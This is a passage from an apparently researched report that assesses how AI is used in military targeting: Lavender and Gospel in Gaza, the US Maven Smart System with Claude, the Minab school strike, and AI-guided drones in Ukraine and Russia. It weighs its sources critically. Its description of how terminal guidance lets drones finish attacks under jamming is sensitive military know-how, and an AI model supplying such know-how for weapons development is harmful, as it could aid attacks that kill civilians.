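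The figure of 3,700 also leaves out most of the civilians whom such strikes could kill. If a bomb kills a militant and ten of his relatives, Lavender's identification of the militant was still correct. The identification may also have been correct if the militant lent his phone to his brother and the army bombed the brother instead. The number of civilians killed in strikes on people Lavender had marked could therefore be far higher than 3,700, even if the army attacked only a small part of the list.

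B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target at that stage of the war and checked dozens a day. He thought he added nothing except a stamp of approval. At 20 seconds each, one person could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The 20 seconds did not include the separate estimate of civilian deaths.

The Gospel investigation explains how a limit such as 15 or 20 civilians worked. Each target file on a private home listed how many civilians an attack would probably kill, and a general order set the highest number that officers could accept. Under an order called "Collateral Damage 5", they could strike any target whose file listed five or fewer civilian deaths. The limit let staff approve many attacks quickly, because nobody had to weigh the importance of each militant against the people living around him. The rule of proportionality requires that weighing, and the military insists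 that its officers do it for every strike.

B. said the limit was 15 in the first week, then fell to five, which made attacks on families at home very difficult, and later rose again. It was much higher for senior commanders. One source said the army had authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's brigade in central Gaza. By comparison, Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, said in 2021 that his forces typically allowed no civilian deaths for a low-level commander.

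If the army had attacked all 37,000 people Lavender marked and killed 15 civilians each time, 555,000 civilians would have died, more than seven times the number of deaths that Gaza's health authorities had recorded by September 2026. The army must therefore have attacked far fewer people than Lavender marked, or killed far fewer civilians in most strikes than the limit of 15 allowed, or both.

The officers also contradict one another about timing. E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, and that the army stopped mainly to save bombs. But other sources said that the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and that staff put tens of thousands of names into the tracking programs some weeks later. If E. is right, the bombing of junior militants was ending just as the least supervised use of Lavender began. People who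 worked in different units could easily remember different dates, but these accounts don't show how many strikes followed the 20-second procedure.

The accounts also disagree on how well the army knew who was inside a house. A source in the Gospel investigation said staff knew exactly how many civilians a strike on any home would kill. B. said that in the first week staff didn't really count the civilians, because they couldn't tell whether people were at home. Abraham reported that automated software had miscounted the civilians in each household.

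### Evidence from elsewhere

In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what looked like part of the army's population data in the source code of a military website about evacuation, apparently published by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and listed each block's population, civilian movements and number of attacks. The population figures matched a census about ten years old. Human Rights Watch could not confirm where the data came from, but they resembled a system that Israeli officers had shown to journalists in October 2023, which tracked more than a million mobile phones to estimate how many people had left each area.

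Officers told the journalists that these estimates affected what they could attack and which weapons they used. Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, and many people could not charge their phones, so a block full of people with dead phones could look empty. The finding supports the officers' statements that the army's estimates of civilian deaths could be badly wrong, but it doesn't confirm anything about Lavender.

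More Israeli witnesses came forward in September 2026 in *NAZA*, a documentary that Abraham directed with Rachel Szor. The title is the military's term for the civilian deaths it expects from a strike. The film centers on interviews with 24 Israeli intelligence officers and soldiers, according to Screen Daily. Intelligence officers in it described an AI-assisted system that used data from thousands of hacked phones to find targets, Balmer reported. They said the words "daddy's home", picked up by a child's phone, were enough to trigger an air strike. This suggests the army used what people said near a phone as well as the phone's location.

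The film adds witnesses, but it is not independent of the earlier investigations, because Abraham worked on all of them and The Guardian produced the film. It also has a point of view. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, presented it as showing that the killing of civilians was calculated and intentional. The military did not immediately respond to Reuters about the film. In its public explanation, which it updated less than six weeks later, the military says it is "completely false" that the tools select targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike unlawfully.

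In 2025 The New York Times reported that Israel had tried some AI tools for the first time in the Gaza war, and the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military used commercial AI and cloud services from American companies. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit. None of this shows that an American company's software chose anyone for attack, since an army can use cloud services to store or translate recordings without using them to propose targets.

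In April 2024, UN special rapporteurs condemned Israel's use of the Gospel and Lavender, according to the OECD's *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks* (2024), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents. The rapporteurs are independent experts who do not speak for the UN. Their condemnation was not an investigation, and it came less than two weeks after Abraham's article on Lavender.

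Several sources support the general picture. The military confirms that the Gospel suggests structures and that Lavender brings together information about people. Unit 8200's AI chief described software that ranks people by how closely they resemble known militants, and Human Rights Watch confirmed that Israel has a tool that signals when a target reaches a certain place. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary published by Opinio Juris, observed that the military doesn't seem to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. However, the figures of 37,000, 10% and 20 seconds still depend on the six officers in the Lavender investigation.

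Outsiders could check those figures only with the military's own records. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded in mid-2024 that the evidence suggested the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but added that nobody could fully judge the claims without access to the systems. The military's defence is also hard to check. It told The Washington Post that its tools had, "if anything", reduced harm to civilians and made the process more accurate, according to a version of the Post's report in the NZ Herald. Testing that would require estimating how many civilians Israel would have killed without the software.

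Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argued that the killing could not have reached the scale it did without AI. He cited a newspaper account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi said the army did not have that many approved targets. In Ben Daniel's view, software then supplied the additional targets. But Netanyahu reportedly answered that he did not care about targets and wanted the air force to bring down buildings, which suggests he might have wanted heavy bombing with or without a target list.

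Ben Daniel's argument about the law is stronger. Lawyers judge attacks one at a time, and software that produces thousands of separate targets gives each strike its own file and justification. Officers can therefore defend each approval without anyone having to answer for the total number of deaths.

David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, warned against jumping to conclusions because the military had not given outsiders access to its system. If things were going wrong, he said, it was "because human beings have the wrong rules", according to The National (2024). Much of what Abraham's officers described fits that view. By their account, people decided to pursue every member of Hamas's military wing regardless of rank, to lower Lavender's threshold when targets ran short, to attack men in their homes, and to accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each man.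 Lavender let the army apply those decisions to tens of thousands of people it had not previously tracked.

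## Platforms that speed up approval: the United States

The Maven Smart System, the best-known American targeting system, puts intelligence from many sources on one map and lets staff take a target from detection to strike without switching programs. It does a different job from Israel's Lavender, though the two overlap because Maven can also suggest and rank targets. Officials mostly praise Maven for the time it saves.

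### How Maven works

Project Maven began in 2017, when Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, set up a team to bring AI into military operations. American drones had filmed far more of Iraq and Afghanistan than analysts could watch, and software could go through the video first. Google helped at the start but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir then became the main industry partner, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

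The wider Maven programme includes object detectors from several companies. The Maven Smart System is Palantir's platform, where staff see what the detectors have found. Press reports tend to call both "Maven".

By 2024, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was feeding 179 data sources into its version of Maven. The platform can merge drone video, radar, intercepted communications and documents, many of them in incompatible formats. Before Maven, analysts sometimes had to compare printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was the project's founding director, said staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

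CSIS and *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) both describe how a detection becomes a target. Suppose a drone films a truck carrying a rocket launcher. A detector draws a yellow box around the truck on an analyst's screen, and the analyst confirms or corrects the label. If staff decide to treat the truck as a target, the software lists the aircraft and other weapons within reach and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. An officer picks one, and the request goes through the chain of command for approval. After the strike, staff use the same program to examine and record the damage.

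People confirm the detection, choose the weapon and approve the attack, while Maven speeds up the handovers between these steps. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that people used to do the same work across eight or nine systems, moving detections between them by hand.

Maven also contains a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. Until at least early 2026 this was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Staff can ask it questions in plain English, have it look for patterns in thousands of detections, or get suggestions for what to do next. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson, for her book *Project Maven*, that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold speedup from the detectors. CSIS repeats both figures without citing any measurements.

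Speeding up the process doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its training data came disproportionately from deserts, and it did worse in other environments. The detectors may well be better now, since CSIS reports that the platform overall has improved dramatically since 2024. An analyst who checks every yellow box can catch false detections, but she won't find vehicles the detector missed unless she also watches the video.

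### The claim that 20 soldiers can do the work of 2,000

Probasco's study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is the source of the widely repeated claim that about 20 soldiers using Maven could match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war that began in 2003.

The soldiers belonged to the 18th Airborne Corps, an army formation that deploys at short notice. The corps developed the platform through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers practised finding possible targets, ruling out unlawful ones, ranking the rest and assigning them to firing units. They began with simulations and worked up to firing live rounds at practice targets. Companies revised the software in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises.

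Probasco wrote that the corps had matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war, which many people consider the most efficient in US military history. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. She did not publish what the corps had measured, because the platform was still in military use. "Performance" might mean the number of targets per hour or the time from detection to strike. It is unlikely to include harm to civilians, because no civilians lived among the practice targets.

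The headcount is also imprecise because it includes only the 20 people in the targeting cell. At least 21 companies worked on the platform, and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises, so part of the work may have moved to the companies instead of disappearing.

Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. That rate would allow 3.6 seconds per decision if one commander made them all, or 72 seconds if 20 people divided them equally and worked in parallel.

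Soldiers switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy dropping, and when changing weather made one perform worse, they asked the developers to improve it. Such problems are probably easier to spot in an exercise, where somebody knows what the practice targets are, than in a war.

### From Somalia to Yemen

US forces began using Maven's detectors in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). This investigation for the monitoring group Airwars draws on Manson's book.

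In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He said the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but people wrongly treated the civilians in it as a threat.

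Shabibi also found that civilian harm from US strikes in Somalia increased after Maven was introduced there. Outsiders can't tell whether AI contributed, because the military keeps the number of AI-assisted strikes secret, but the figures don't support the claim that AI made strikes safer.

In February 2024, Schuyler Moore, US Central Command's chief technology officer, publicly confirmed that AI algorithms had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes on 2 February, according to Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*. In those strikes, American aircraft attacked seven facilities in Iraq and Syria in retaliation for a deadly attack on US personnel in Jordan. The US also used AI to find targets in Yemen, according to The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen* (2024).

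Airwars reported that Iraq's government complained that the strikes of 2 February had hit its security forces and civilian sites. "Narrow down" could mean that the software found new targets or that it sorted through places the military already knew. Moore's statement therefore shows that AI was involved in the strikes, but not whether it caused any mistakes.

In early 2026, US forces reportedly used Claude, through an unspecified Palantir system, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Claude's role in the operation remains unclear.

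### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Central Command figures cited by Vision of Humanity.

Stanley, a Pentagon official, said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, which he called "using AI at scale", according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Another official, James Mazol, said the number of Maven users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 by September.

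Stanley's figures average about 342 targets a day. That fits an estimate from CSIS, reported by Al-Monitor, that the campaign settled into a pace of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* suggests that the scale and pace of the joint US and Israeli operations were new, but the average pace alone wasn't unprecedented. By +972 Magazine's count, Israel averaged 429 targets a day in the first 35 days of its war in Gaza, though the two armies may count targets differently and Iran is a far larger country. The first day in Iran stands out more. CSIS called it a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System, though the US could also have prepared many of those targets long before the war.

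According to The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that Maven, with Claude built in, suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Guardian reported that Palantir's system also recommended weapons based on stock levels and past results, and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons.

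Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said people would always decide what to shoot and when. He also said AI could do in seconds work that once took hours or even days, according to RTÉ.

These accounts establish that the US used Maven, which included Claude, to help choose targets in Iran. They don't establish how many of the 13,000 targets the software proposed, how many were already on military lists, or what Claude contributed as distinct from the detectors and the rest of the platform. In April, Al-Monitor reported that the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

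### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission said that two cruise missiles had killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are as high as about 180.

The school is on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Just Security describes those buildings as a lawful target. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that a fair amount of information about the school was public.

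Old data seem to have been the main cause of the Minab school strike. In March, according to Futurism, The New York Times reported a preliminary finding that Central Command officers had set the coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for "expediency". The Pentagon's own software for developing targets contained those warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

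For months, AI's role in the strike was only suspected. The New York Times reported that investigators were looking into whether AI models or other data programs were to blame, but officials told the newspaper that the bombing was ultimately a human error. Former military officials gave Semafor a similar account.

Stronger evidence came in October, when people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school a Revolutionary Guard facility. They said Maven then included the school among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

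The evidence that now ties AI to the strike comes from anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has not confirmed it. It is evidence that software recommended the school as a target, not that software ordered or carried out the attack. None of these reports shows that a detector mistook the building for a military one, or that Claude picked it. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry.

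The strike might have happened without Maven, because staff using the same outdated records could have made the same mistake. However, Bloomberg's sources said Maven had reduced the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. They also said specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked their absence partly to staff cuts. Both changes would have left fewer chances to compare the old record with a recent satellite image.

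Bloomberg's sources said people trusted the software too much, while CNN's said people ignored its warnings. Both accounts can be true, since staff may have accepted a target because it was on the recommended list and dismissed an alert that the data was old because checking it would have slowed them down.

The Pentagon has said little publicly about the school strike. It opened a formal investigation but had not published the findings by late October. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reported that President Donald Trump had earlier tried to blame Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that Cooper told lawmakers in May the inquiry was "coming to an end". According to members of Congress cited by Egypt Independent, a general from outside Central Command had submitted a first version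 of the report in April, and Central Command then held on to it. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November midterm elections.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and begun using more AI to verify intelligence. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. This check would address the error in Minab better than a more accurate object detector would, but it would still depend on staff acting on the alerts, which CNN's sources said they had failed to do.

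The legal criticism does not depend on AI's role. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

### Who sets the limits

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve some kinds. The directive mostly covers weapons that can select and attack targets themselves, so it does little to limit a platform on which a person approves each strike. The Pentagon can also rewrite it without asking Congress.

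Anthropic's contract terms restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. CSIS reports that the Pentagon had accepted these terms, but while renegotiating a contract from July 2025 it demanded that Anthropic drop them and allow "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused.

The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which requires defense vendors to remove Claude from products they use in their Pentagon work. Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. But the military kept using it in Iran, according to Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours*. Replacing Claude would take time. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that connecting other models to classified systems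 took a lot of work.

Anthropic's two restrictions would probably not have prevented the reported uses of Claude in Iran. If people approved every strike, as Cooper said, Claude was not running a fully autonomous weapon, and gathering intelligence on Iran is not domestic surveillance. Even if Anthropic had won the dispute, the Pentagon could have kept using Claude to help choose and rank targets.

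The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's response. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

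A company can still refuse to sell its model on the Pentagon's terms, but the ruling makes refusal riskier, because a designation can also cut the company off from the Pentagon's other suppliers. Because SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have all agreed to provide their technology on classified networks, one company's refusal is unlikely to keep a capability out of the military's hands for long. The lasting limits will be those in law and in the Pentagon's own rules.

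## Weapons that recognise targets: Ukraine and Russia

In the war between Russia and Ukraine, much of the AI is on the weapon itself. Drones make about 95% of battlefield strikes, according to Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure includes drones that a pilot steers all the way to the target. A smaller number carry a computer that can follow an object in the camera image and fly the drone into it, and a few may also be able to choose the object.

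### Why jamming led to onboard AI

Ukraine's most common strike drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot flies by radio while watching live video from its camera. Jammers cut the radio link by broadcasting powerful noise on the same frequencies. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for its March 2025 report *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. She found that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within 200 to 300 metres, and use bigger ones to cover much larger areas. Ukraine's own jammers often disrupt its drones too.

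Hills and buildings can also block the pilot's signal, and the video can arrive two or three seconds late, during which a truck doing 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres. Operators told Bondar that missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and that even very skilled pilots manage only 30 to 50%.

Drones can also avoid jamming without AI by trailing a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, which leaves no radio signal to jam. By September 2026 such drones made up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, *20% to 70%*, 2026). The pilot normally stays in control until impact. But the cable adds weight, so the drone carries less explosive and can't stay in the air as long (CSIS, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*).

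Both armies also want to protect their pilots, who have become prime targets, according to the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and wants to keep them out of direct combat. These are reasons to go further than terminal guidance, which still needs a pilot until the last kilometre.

### How terminal guidance works

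Manufacturers told Bondar that VGI-9 was one of the most widely used targeting systems. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission and flies the drone towards the target area. The screen shows an enlarged view in one corner and how bad the interference is. If the drone meets jamming, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds its altitude, speed and direction until it is through. The pilot then looks for a target, confirms it by eye and locks on, after which the software flies the drone. The pilot can still make small corrections while the radio works, for example to hit a tank where its armour is thinnest, but the drone completes the attack even if the radio fails.

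The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a module that does much the same and costs about $50 to $100. One algorithm follows the target from frame to frame, another flies the drone, and a neural network redraws the target's outline as the target moves.

Locking on to a target works against portable jammers because the pilot can do it before the drone enters their range. Ukrainian software could once recognise targets from only about 300 metres away, roughly the edge of such a jammer's range. By early 2025 the recognition distance averaged about 1 km in combat and was up to 2 km in ideal conditions. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last kilometre in 36 seconds.

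If a civilian car pulls up beside the target during those 36 seconds, the pilot may be unable to stop the strike. When an ordinary FPV drone loses its link, the attack usually fails, but a drone with terminal guidance continues its attack. The rule of precautions may require the pilot to call off the strike, which is possible only while the link lasts. That doesn't necessarily make terminal guidance unlawful, since nobody can recall an artillery shell either.

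Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood, follows a moving object that stands out from its background, according to the CSIS study of Russia. It can't distinguish a tank from a bus, so the pilot's judgment is the only check on what it hits. The Ukrainian company ZIR System uses a trained model that detects targets by itself from 1 km away. The model's categories include infantry and tanks, but also civilian cars and minivans, and recognising a vehicle doesn't establish who is inside it.

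A drone that searches for its own target is an autonomous weapon and may attack something no person has seen. It can use almost the same hardware as a drone with terminal guidance. ZIR's developers, for example, want their system to fly out, search a zone and attack without any link to an operator. ZIR can already detect targets, so much of the remaining step is deciding to stop requiring the pilot's confirmation.

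| Type of drone | Who picks the target | What happens under jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled FPV | The pilot | The attack usually fails |
| Fibre-optic | The pilot | The pilot keeps control through the cable |
| Terminal guidance | The pilot, before lock-on | The drone completes the attack alone |
| Searching drone | Software, from categories that people set | The drone carries on, because it needs no link |

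### How much it improves the hit rate

Bondar's best-known finding is that this kind of guidance raises the share of successful strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. Several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on this estimate, which is the basis for it. The CSIS study does not say how many missions were flown or describe a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software. Companies that sell drones or guidance also have an interest in a high figure.

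The study's figure of a three- to fourfold improvement fits only if the starting rate is about 20%. A rise from 10% to 70% would be sevenfold. Skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50% of the time, so reaching 70 to 80% would multiply their success rate by 1.4 to 2.7. Novices therefore gain the most, and they can learn to use the software in half an hour to a day.

A higher success rate could greatly reduce the number of drones an army needs. At 15%, it needs nearly seven drones on average for each hit, but at 75% it needs fewer than two. Bondar's own figures are one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, which implies a starting rate of about 12%.

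"Success" is also defined fairly loosely here. Operators expect the drone to hit a tank or trench, though not necessarily its weakest point. A hit rate measures only whether the drone reached whatever the pilot marked, so hitting a marked ambulance would also count as a success.

In June 2026, Fedorov announced that an AI-driven interceptor had destroyed a Shahed, a long-range Russian attack drone, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). He said 95% of the process was automated, and the operator clicked only once. That figure describes one combat trial and doesn't show how often such interceptors succeed. They also raise fewer legal problems than drones that attack vehicles or buildings, because a Shahed has nobody on board.

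### How many drones have it

In 2024 Ukraine's forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones the country built that year. The true share of drones with AI may have been higher, because The Fourth Law had also integrated its AI module with drones from dozens of manufacturers.

Most later counts are of companies and don't show how many drones those companies make. Ukraine's digital ministry says that more than 100 companies are developing drones with machine vision, according to Resilience Media's *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov*. These companies include NORDA Dynamics and Vyriy Drone, which both use "pixel lock", a technique for keeping a drone fixed on one part of the image. The National Guard's figures give a rough upper limit for one force. If 70% of its drones have cables, and pilots steer those all the way to the target, no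 more than 30% can depend on terminal guidance.

All mass-produced versions of Russia's Molniya drone have basic AI guidance, according to the CSIS study of Russia. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets, which are older and more sophisticated attack drones. The first Molniyas reportedly cost around $300 each, while a Lancet costs about $50,000.

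In May 2025, Russian developers announced mass production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that they say strikes targets its operators have chosen, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an AI drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Jack" described the state of the technology as "task-level autonomy", meaning functions such as tracking, assisted navigation and terminal guidance.

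### Russian drones that may choose targets

Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in June 2025 that one Russian drone, the V2U, does more than this and could "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (Hubina, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, 2025). The drone's computer was built around a Jetson Orin, a small module that the American company Nvidia sells for uses such as robotics. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian communications expert, had already described unidentified Russian AI drones, possibly V2Us, that first appeared in Sumy in February 2025 (Euromaidan Press, *New Russian AI drones outsmart Ukraine’s electronic warfare*, 2025).

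The agency belongs to one side in the war and has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as indiscriminate and in drawing attention to their Western parts. It also holds the wreckage, so outside researchers have to rely heavily on what Ukraine shows or tells them.

The CSIS study of Russia, which draws on Ukrainian technical analysis, concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat. V2U drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, so an operator could have controlled them. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other communication link. The drones reportedly ran YOLOv5, a widely available object detector, trained to recognise vehicles, infrastructure and human activity.

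The missing modem is good evidence that nobody could steer the later drones in flight, but a drone can also fly to preset coordinates without a link. The argument that the drones chose their own targets therefore depends on the object detector and on how the drones behaved.

The presence of a Jetson Orin computer is little proof that a weapon can recognise targets. The German company Quantum Systems puts one in the Vector, a reconnaissance drone that Ukraine uses to spot targets for other weapons. Ukrainian intelligence reported finding one in a new Russian cruise missile, according to The Insider. Some long-range Ukrainian drones use an onboard computer to navigate by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. A Ukrainian military official called the MS001, a newer version of the Shahed, a "digital predator" that identifies targets on its own, according to Tyson, in *Russia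 allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. The drone's Jetson Orin makes that possible, but it could be there for a simpler task.

According to CSIS, seven V2U drones left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. This was probably the 24 May attack on a market in Velykyi Burluk, which Beskrestnov reported and Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* also covers. But V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems, so a person could have redirected the group. Calibre Defence also cautions that the claim of autonomy probably needs a lot of qualification.

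CSIS questions some claims about Russian AI. A Lancet operator described an AI feature that "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a Lancet attacking a naval drone told CSIS that the Lancet's flight path looked human-controlled.

### Has a machine already chosen and killed someone?

This claim became famous in 2021 because of the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge and dives at its target. That March, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which investigates breaches of UN sanctions, reported on fighting in 2020 between the UN-recognised government and forces led by the commander Khalifa Haftar. It said that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down Haftar's forces as they retreated. According to the panel, these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link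 to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, although many news reports presented its account as the first case of an autonomous drone hunting people. It identified no particular attack or victim, and gave no evidence that operators had used an autonomous mode in combat. The phrase about programming describes what the weapon could do, and a person could have chosen every target. The manufacturer, STM, said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. STM had an interest in saying so, but the report contained nothing to disprove it. The report is better evidence that the Kargu-2 had reached Libya than that it had selected targets there on its own.

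In June 2026, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer said that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a test two years earlier, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which cites New Scientist. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two soldiers reportedly died. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and says the drones had a "Terminator mode".

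If the account is true, software picked out particular people and killed them. But the account is unconfirmed and comes from a company that makes drones. Bondar concluded in March 2025, after the supposed test, that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* reports that she also told Nover in an interview that "killer robots" had not been deployed, and notes that she once advised Ukraine's government. She could easily have missed a single secret test, though.

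Another Ukrainian company, Strategy Force Solutions, said in May 2025 that it had completed combat missions with attack drones that seek out targets on their own after a larger "mothership" drone releases them. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Deploys AI Drone Motherships in First Autonomous Combat Strikes* reported the claim, which again comes from the manufacturer.

The best-documented case is a Russian attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. Kramer reported that a drone heading for the station crashed into a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Ukrainian commanders and investigators believe that people programmed the drone to fly to the station, and that its software then chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

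The fatal drone was one of about six flying together, none of which was transmitting radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). The drones had cameras and Jetson Orin computing modules, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The module in the fatal drone was not encrypted. Ukrainian officials said it held images of the terrain for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. Such code is much stronger evidence than a computer whose purpose is unknown.

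Most of the evidence still comes from Ukrainian sources. Officials showed The New York Times the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules inside were its own. But Meduza noted that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the article. Outsiders have not published their own analysis of the code. Bondar, who was not part of the Ukrainian investigation, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

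A person chose the petrol station, and the drone's software probably chose what to hit there. The software seems to have been looking for tanks of gas, but the drone missed them and killed three people whom the software had probably not selected. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Some accounts claimed more than this evidence supports, including Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), which described the deaths as what experts believed were the first that Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop".

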